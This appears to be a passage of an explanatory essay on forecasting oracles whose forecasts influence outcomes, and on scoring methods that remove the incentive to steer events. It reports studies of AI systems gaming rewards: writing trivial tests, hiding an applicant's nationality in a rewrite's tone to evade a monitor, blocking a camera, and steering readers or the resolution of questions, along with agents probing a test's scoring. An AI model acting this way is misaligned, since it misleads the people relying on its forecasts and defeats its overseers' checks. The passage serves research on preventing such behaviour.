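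Demski's 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* explores these issues through a machine that predicts everything from the weather to politics. Such a machine could arrive at self-fulfilling prophecies by learning from its record, without searching for them. If it also learned to anticipate how its predictions would shift, it might reach one immediately. When several prophecies would fulfil themselves, some part of its calculation would then determine which one came true.

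A developer could also remove the reward for making events predictable by counting only the amount by which a forecast's loss exceeds that of an ideal forecast scored on the same outcome. For the Brier score, the expected excess is (p − f)², where p is the forecast and f is the event's real chance. This is 0.01 for a forecast of 0% and zero for 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, a forecaster's average excess shrinks to zero if and only if its average error does. But nobody knows f for a single event. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model of a prediction market, the price is close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight, since no trader can gain much by using the price to influence the event.

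### An adviser who steers the choice

A regulator who reads that a bank may fail wants to know what to do about it. If forecasts affect the bank only through the regulator's decision, the oracle can give one forecast for each possible decision. If one option is to guarantee deposits, reading the forecast for that option doesn't change what the guarantee would do. But the oracle can now influence which decision the regulator makes.

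Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that scoring an oracle only on its forecast for the policy that is adopted can reward a false forecast. In a climate version of their example, Congress adopts whichever policy the oracle says is more likely to halve emissions. The true chance is 50% with a carbon tax and 25% with subsidies. If the oracle is honest, Congress adopts the tax and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the oracle says the tax has only a 20% chance of working, Congress adopts the subsidies and the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because Congress never tries the tax.

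The oracle gains here because failure under the subsidies is easier to predict than the result of the tax. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Their proof covers rules that treat all outcomes alike, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores.

A forecaster might also steer a decision towards the subject it knows most about. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company will invest in solar or wind power, and a market rewards experts for improving its forecasts. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If she reports this, the company invests in wind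 and she earns nothing, because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose the policy at random, with known chances, and divide the score by the chance of the policy chosen. Let r be a policy's chance of adoption and S the expected score of the forecast for it. That forecast contributes

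r × (S/r) = S

to the oracle's total expected score. The chance r cancels, so the oracle gains nothing by changing it. Each forecast counts as if Congress were certain to try that policy.

In the climate example, suppose the policy with the better forecast has a 95% chance of adoption and the other has a 5% chance. An honest oracle's expected losses on the two forecasts add up to 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. If it says 20% for the tax, its expected loss on that forecast rises to 0.34, whichever policy Congress is more likely to adopt. Lying now raises its expected total loss by 0.09, to 0.53.

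Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be graded and the questions less likely to be graded count for more when they are.

Every policy needs some chance of adoption, because no score can correct a forecast about a policy that Congress will never try.

The first drawback of this method is noise. If a policy with a 5% chance of adoption is adopted, the method multiplies the forecast's score by 20. A forecast of 50% always has a Brier loss of 0.25, so its weighted loss is 5 one time in twenty and zero otherwise. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is about 1.09. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, a tenth of the average, would take 1,900 decisions.

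The second drawback is that Congress would adopt the policy it believed was worse in 95 of those 1,900 cases. In the climate example, each such choice lowers the chance of halving emissions by 25 percentage points, an average loss of 1.25 points per decision over all decisions. If the chance of such a choice were one in a thousand instead of one in twenty, the average loss would be only 0.025 points, but the multiplier would be 1,000 and the oracle would need far more decisions to learn from.

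Rare draws also have to be binding. If Congress would refuse to adopt a disastrous policy when it is drawn, the policy's real chance is zero, and an oracle that expects the refusal has no reason to forecast honestly about it. Chen and colleagues note that the decision-maker, here Congress, can choose the chances after reading the forecasts, as long as every chance is above zero.

A decision-maker can avoid the random draw by asking the oracle only for a recommendation and rewarding it according to how good the outcome is. Congress would then have to assign a value to every possible outcome. The oracle would also have a direct stake in what happens. Designs that keep outcomes out of its reward are meant to prevent this.

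### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids both the random draw and the list of values by using two or more forecasters. Each one's score is

its own proper score − the average proper score of the others,

with all the scores based on the policy that the decision-maker adopts. If one forecaster steers Congress towards a more predictable policy, its rivals find that policy easier to predict too, and the advantage cancels out.

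Hudson pairs this score with an optimistic decision-maker, who believes the most favourable forecast for each policy. Suppose two forecasters both know the true chances in the climate example. If one honestly says 20% for the tax and the other says 50%, Congress believes the 50% and adopts the tax. The dishonest forecaster's loss is higher than its rival's by 0.3², or 0.09. If the dishonest forecaster instead exaggerates the subsidies' chance to 80%, Congress adopts the subsidies, and the forecaster's loss is higher than an honest rival's by 0.55², or about 0.30.

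Hudson proves that Congress adopts the best policy in every equilibrium, and that all the forecasters are honest about that policy. Any other rule that treats outcomes alike and achieves this must also be zero-sum, meaning that one forecaster's gain is always another's loss. Forecasts about rejected policies can still be wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to know what those policies would have done. If Congress chose at random among the policies it was willing to risk, that would reward forecasters for honesty about each one.

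Conditional forecasts also have to describe each option in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not each dish. A forecaster could then influence what the professor orders by predicting that the professor won't enjoy the meal. Describing every detail produces a huge number of options, but a decision-maker can narrow a thousand options to one in about ten comparisons by repeatedly splitting them into two groups and keeping the better group.

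The main theorems assume that every forecaster knows the true chances. If one doesn't, another may again gain by steering the decision. Suppose Congress averages the forecasts instead of believing the most favourable one. Both forecasters know that the tax has a 50% chance. The first also knows that the subsidies have a 25% chance, but the second believes they have a 40% chance. If both are honest, Congress adopts the tax and both score zero. If the first says 0% for the tax, its average falls to 25%, below the subsidies' 32.5%. Congress then adopts the subsidies, and the first forecaster gains 0.15², or about 0.02. A Congress that believed the most favourable forecast would ignore this lie, but it would also believe any forecaster who made an honest mistake in a policy's favour.

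Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A small neural network forecast the outcome of each action, and a simulated user favoured the actions that looked best. Hudson deliberately let training adjust the forecasts based on how they affected the user's choice. With ordinary scoring, the network became more accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The user's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept getting better.

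The rivals in this simulation came from one network. In one version, Hudson scored the network against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. Their scores were always equal, but training could still calculate how a small change would give the network an advantage over its copy. In another version, random changes inside the network produced two different forecasts. This version also worked on a network that had already learned to manipulate the user, and it stopped the manipulation faster than training in which forecasts couldn't affect the choice.

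### Language models with readers

Apparently nobody has trained a language model on published forecasts that influenced their own outcomes. The two surveys from 2026 cover predictive models in general, and the experiments by Hudson and by Oesterheld and colleagues used small simulations. The forecasters described earlier learned mostly from past events, which no forecast could change.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that policy gradients, methods that reinforce well-rewarded attempts, normally maximize the score with the effects of the forecast included. Reinforcement learning for language models belongs to this family. But the arithmetic suggests that when training compares several attempts at a question, as GRPO does, the result depends heavily on whether the attempts share an outcome.

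Suppose two attempts at the first bank question give forecasts of 40% and 50%. If the developer could publish each forecast about a different but similar bank, the expected losses would be 0.244 and 0.250. Training would therefore favour the 40% forecast and move the oracle away from the accurate answer.

Now suppose the newspaper prints one of the two forecasts, chosen by a coin toss, and the developer scores both against what happens to the same bank. If it prints 40%, the real chance is 42%, and the 40% attempt's expected loss is lower by 0.006. If it prints 50%, the real chance is 50%, and the 50% attempt's expected loss is lower by 0.010. On average, training favours 50%, the accurate forecast. Comparing attempts on a shared outcome works much like Hudson's joint scoring, because both attempts benefit equally from a more predictable bank.

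A developer would lose this protection if the oracle made only one attempt per question and the developer compared its reward with a second network's estimate, as PPO allows. If a forecast then made a bank more predictable, the reward would exceed the estimate, and training would reinforce that forecast. The developer would also select for such forecasts by training several versions of the oracle, publishing each one's forecasts about different banks, and keeping the version with the best score.

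## Do delayed rewards teach an oracle to influence outcomes?

Suppose a city asks its oracle in December 2026 whether it will have a sea wall by the end of 2060, and the developer waits for the outcome before rewarding the answer. For 34 years, councillors can read the forecast, quote it in budget debates and act on it. The worry that such a wait would teach the oracle to steer the city rests on four steps:

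1. Training strengthens whatever came before an above-average reward. It doesn't distinguish a forecast that scored well because it was well judged from one that scored well because it changed the event.
2. If the update waits for the outcome, the incentivized episode described in *Scheming AIs* runs to 2060.
3. In that time, the answer can help to make itself true. Suppose a forecast of 95% has a 5% chance each year of persuading the council to commit to the wall. The chance that it eventually does so is 40% after ten years and 83% after 34.
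4. Training therefore favours answers that bring the outcome into line with the forecast.

These steps show that an incentive exists, but not that an oracle would learn to follow it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the score, and "revealed" only if training would teach that behaviour; otherwise it stays hidden. Training can strengthen a behaviour only if it appears in some attempt and that attempt earns more reward than others.

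An oracle that states only a number can still stumble on ways of influencing people, because it states different numbers on different attempts, and a number alone can change what people do. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two, while an AI predicted their choices. When the AI always predicted two boxes, people's behaviour shifted and the predictions became more accurate. When it always predicted one box, accuracy stayed about the same.

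Luck makes it harder for training to credit such influence. An honest forecast of 70% gets a reward of −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't. When the true chance is 70%, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.18. If influencing readers added 0.01 to the average reward, the difference would reach twice its standard error after about 2,700 influential forecasts and 2,700 others, each about a separate event. A loop that issues 500 questions a day would produce that many forecasts in eleven days, so waiting ten years for the answers would delay the learning but not prevent it.

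### Replay, next-day training and a ten-year wait

An episode's length depends on whether the answer can still affect the outcome, not on the question's time horizon. When a developer replays past questions, the outcomes are already fixed. A model with a 1930 cut-off could train on twenty-year questions, and each episode would last only as long as it took to answer and score one. In *Future-as-Label*, the model that looks up the outcomes never sees the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues point out that the lookup model's mistakes therefore add noise to the reward but give the forecaster nothing to exploit.

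| | Replay of past questions | Next-day live training | Ten-year live training |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the outcome happens | Before the model answers | About a day afterwards | Ten years afterwards |
| Ways to influence the event | None | Few, if nobody reads the forecast | Many, if people read it |
| Updates in the first ten years | As many as computing power allows | About 3,650 | None |

FutureWorld, the next-day training system, stores the model's forecasts until the outcomes arrive, so the model has almost no opportunity to influence those outcomes. Publishing the forecasts each evening would change this for some questions. For example, the daily test that Han and colleagues built alongside the system includes a question about which words Google will say on its next earnings call, and an executive who read the forecast could make it come true by saying one word.

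A ten-year wait gives an oracle the most time to influence events, but the first update comes after the model is obsolete. A wait of weeks or months with published forecasts may be the most dangerous arrangement, because readers have time to react and the model can be updated many times while people still use it. Turtel and colleagues didn't test training on the results of a deployed model's forecasts, but they say it is being actively explored.

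Replay neither rewards nor penalises an oracle for influencing events. Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data could still steer outcomes after release if it knows that its predictions affect them. Its scores on past questions wouldn't reveal this tendency.

Replay also keeps an oracle from influencing the event but doesn't keep it from tampering with the grader. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents that broke out of a cybersecurity test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. An oracle that can run code needs a grader it can't access, even if all its questions are about past events.

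### Choosing questions and escaping the score

An oracle that can choose its questions can also raise its reward by picking ones whose outcomes it controls. Suppose one question is about an event with a fixed chance of 70%, and another is whether the oracle's next report will exceed 1,000 words. An honest forecast of the first has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. On the second, the oracle can answer 100% and then write a long report, for a loss of 0. Training would favour choosing the second question, although the answer is useless.

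Such a preference needn't involve influence, because a question about whether the sun will rise also carries no penalty. An oracle that writes its own questions could also set a threshold that the outcome is sure to pass, or name a web page it can edit as the source that settles the question.

A model can also gain by declining to answer. If silence gets a reward of 0 and a forecast gets minus its Brier loss, answering never scores higher than silence. Han and colleagues prevent this by giving a reward of −1, the lowest possible, whenever the model fails to state a valid probability. A reward of −0.25 for silence would be enough for an honest forecaster, whose expected loss never exceeds 0.25.

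A less obvious way for an oracle to lower its loss is to affect whether a question resolves at all. FutureWorld drops questions when it can't find the outcome on schedule. Its models had no way to cause this, but a more capable oracle might. Suppose events of some kind each have a 70% chance of happening, and the oracle persuades the people who run the results website to report only the ones that happen. The rest then drop out of training, so a forecast of 100% is right in every scored case, and the average loss falls from 0.21 to 0.

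A fixed penalty for unresolved questions is a poor remedy. At 0.25 per question, the oracle's average loss would be 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, still below 0.21. A penalty of 1 would remove the incentive for the trick when each attempt has its own outcome. But if training compares several attempts at one question, they all receive the same penalty, and subtracting their average score cancels it.

A better remedy is to ask the oracle for the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "no result by the deadline". The oracle then gains nothing by hiding failures, because it is as uncertain between success and no result as it was between success and failure. Developers can also check again later. Han and colleagues wait two days instead of one for outcomes in their daily test, so that more questions resolve.

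### Outside questions and baselines

FutureWorld's software chooses the questions, so the model can't favour easy ones, but it can still gain by influencing outcomes. An oracle asked about an event with a 70% chance of happening can cut its expected loss from 0.21 to 0 if it finds a way to determine the outcome. A developer could exclude every question whose outcome a reader might affect, but that would exclude most policy questions.

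Another remedy is to score the oracle against a baseline, such as the market price before it answers. Its reward is the baseline's Brier loss minus its own. The table shows how this affects honest forecasts and forecasts of events the oracle controls.

| Question | Baseline forecast | Oracle's expected loss | Expected gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certainty | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed chance of 70% | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
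| Fixed chance of 70%, poorly informed baseline | 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| The oracle makes the event happen | 70% | 0 | 0.09 |
| The oracle prevents the event | 70% | 0 | 0.49 |
| The oracle causes an unlikely event | 1% | 0 | 0.98 |

The baseline works as intended on the first three questions. The oracle earns nothing for predicting certainties and gains by knowing more than the market. But the baseline makes influence more dangerous, because an oracle that controls an event gains most by producing whatever outcome the market thought least likely. Under the plain Brier score, it would do equally well by causing or preventing the event.

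Using other attempts at the same question as the baseline doesn't solve this problem. Suppose three attempts predict a 70% chance of an event and a fourth predicts 100%. If the true chance is 70% and no attempt can affect the event, the fourth attempt's expected reward is about 0.07 below the group's average. If the fourth attempt also makes the event happen, its reward is about 0.07 above the average. Comparing attempts on a shared outcome cancels the benefit of making the event more predictable only if the other attempts can predict it too, so an attempt that secretly influences the event keeps its advantage.

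### Bettors and the Paris thermometer

Prediction markets give people a similar incentive, since a bet on an unlikely outcome pays the most. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that on 15 April 2026, the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport jumped above every other reading in the Paris area. The jump earned $21,398 for an anonymous user of Polymarket, whose bet was on a high of 22°C. According to NPR (2026), the user deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

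Technicians from Météo-France, the French weather service, inspected the station, and the service filed a tampering complaint with airport police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). In *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report successful bets on two temperature spikes that month. The authorities were still investigating in late April. Most online speculation about the method involved a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer.

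If the suspicion is right, someone found it far easier to heat one thermometer than to forecast the weather. Tampering didn't require a long delay, only an easy way to change the reading that settled the bet. FutureWorld includes the same kind of question about Dallas. An oracle can't physically heat a sensor, but one with internet access might be able to reach a weather service's computers or someone with access to the sensor.

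Developers can make such tampering harder by relying on more than one reading. Carter (2026) reports in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* that in August 2026 Polymarket began settling markets on seven cryptocurrencies by a time-weighted average price. If the average covered ten minutes, for example, pushing the price up by 3% for ten seconds would raise it by only 0.05%. A single heated sensor would also have little effect on the median of three weather stations. Using several readings protects the measurement, but it wouldn't stop an oracle from influencing the event itself, for example by persuading a council to build a wall.

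### Hidden incentives in small experiments

Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners would make their own future tasks easier when given the chance. In one test, a program repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Guessing zero for both best predicted the current pair, but guessing above 0.5 for the second number made the first number exactly predictable in the next round. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, always guessing zero for both gives an average total loss of 2 per round. Always guessing just above 0.5 for the second number reduces this to about 1.25.

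Ordinary gradient descent almost never taught learners to make their own next round easier, because it adjusted each guess only for its effect on the current round's loss. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had made their next round easier had lower losses when the program compared them, so it copied them. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons made this behavior more common.

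In the other test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but a full point less in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should always have defected. Ordinary training again gave the intended result, but population-based training often didn't.

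Even without a population, Q-learning went wrong in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its last choice, it mostly earned 0 when it cooperated and −0.5 when it defected. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action, so it credited cooperation with a benefit that came from the previous round's choice.

A third experiment simulated a news recommender whose choices changed readers' interests and determined which readers stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made it shift readers' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems may fail to find an incentive that stronger ones exploit.

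As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that each one's efforts benefited whichever learner came next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in the first two tests, although some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It didn't work for the news recommender, and it wouldn't help with the sea wall, where the developer scores the same forecast that influenced the council.

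These learners were tiny, but the distinction between training methods still matters. In the discussion below *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Paul Christiano says that most algorithms in use roughly converge on maximizing reward within each episode. If so, and if the developer has identified the episode correctly, an oracle is less likely to learn to influence later questions. But it could still learn to influence the outcome of a forecast that resolves in 2060, because that outcome falls within the episode.

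Developers can also bring back the longer-term incentive by choosing among finished models. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of training 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeping the one that does best in the last game. This favours any agent that sacrificed earlier games to prepare for the last one. Researchers who try several training methods and keep the most successful one create a weaker form of the same pressure.

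### Rewarding foresight before the outcome

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied language models that could use one step to corrupt the reward for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits a step only with its immediate reward. That reward can include an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later, but not the actual later results.

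In one task, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. MONA used the same rewards, but the model trained with it earned a lower measured reward and wrote better programs.

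In another task, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. It described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh teacher than for an English one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. Training with MONA prevented the model from learning to hide the nationality.

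The third task gives the most direct evidence about long horizons. An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with one box, then pushing both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward the agent was trained to maximize, and the agent became more likely to block the camera as that number rose.

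Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed released data on a neural network trained on a version of this task. The network cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and never after MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned to recognise good behaviour from examples. The best agent trained this way didn't cheat, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have been too unskilled to cheat.

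MONA stopped working when the approval depended on real consequences. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment with the result of having a frozen copy of the model make the decision. The model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through its tone. A forecast scored in 2060 has the same weakness, because the oracle's reward depends on what its forecast causes, even though it takes only one step.

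To apply MONA to the sea wall question, a developer would have to reward the forecast as soon as the oracle gives it, based on an overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a prediction market, a tournament or a research project could supply that approval. All three options bring back the problems of proxy labels and judged reasoning, because the oracle can still gain by misleading whoever approves its answers.

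Immediate approval can also reward influence if the overseer bases it on a forecast's predicted effects. *Scheming AIs* notes that a supervisor who perfectly predicted an action's consequences could produce the same training updates as one who waited to see them. If an overseer approved whichever forecast they expected to be most accurate after the council had read it, they would reward self-fulfilling forecasts without any delay. To avoid this, the overseer would need to judge how accurate each forecast would be if nobody read it.

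*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related language models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks that involve using tools. R1-Zero, which had much more reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the evaluation substantially more often. This supports the claim that rewarding results can teach models to exploit the way people measure those results, but the comparison covers only two models, and the tasks didn't involve forecasting.

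### Training forecasters whose readers react

To find out whether delay teaches forecasters to influence events, researchers could train copies of one forecaster in a simulated city where other language models play the councillors. Every question would be about an outcome 100 turns away, to keep the difficulty equal. Four copies would differ only in when the councillors saw their forecasts: immediately, ten turns before the outcome, one turn before, or never. A fifth copy would train on recordings of games in which nobody had read a forecast.

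Each attempt at a question would need its own run of the game, so that training could credit each attempt for the effects of its own forecast. All five copies would get the same number of questions and updates. After training, the councillors would read every copy's forecasts at the start of new games.

The researchers could replay each new game many times with forecasts from 0% to 100% and count how often the event happened after each one. This would show which forecasts were accurate and which had the best expected score. A copy that had learned to influence outcomes would give the forecast with the best expected score, even when a different one was accurate.

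If steering increased with the time councillors had to react during training, delay itself would be dangerous. If one turn was enough to teach steering, developers should worry more about who reads the forecasts than about how long the outcome takes. If the copy trained on recordings also steered as soon as it had readers, Hudson's warning would be right, and training on past questions wouldn't be enough to make an oracle safe.

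The same games could test whether an oracle prefers questions it can affect. Each copy would choose between a question with a fixed 70% chance and one that the councillors could settle after reading its forecast. About 200 choices would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split. Simulated councillors may be easier to influence than real ones, so the researchers should repeat the tests with people playing some of the councillors.
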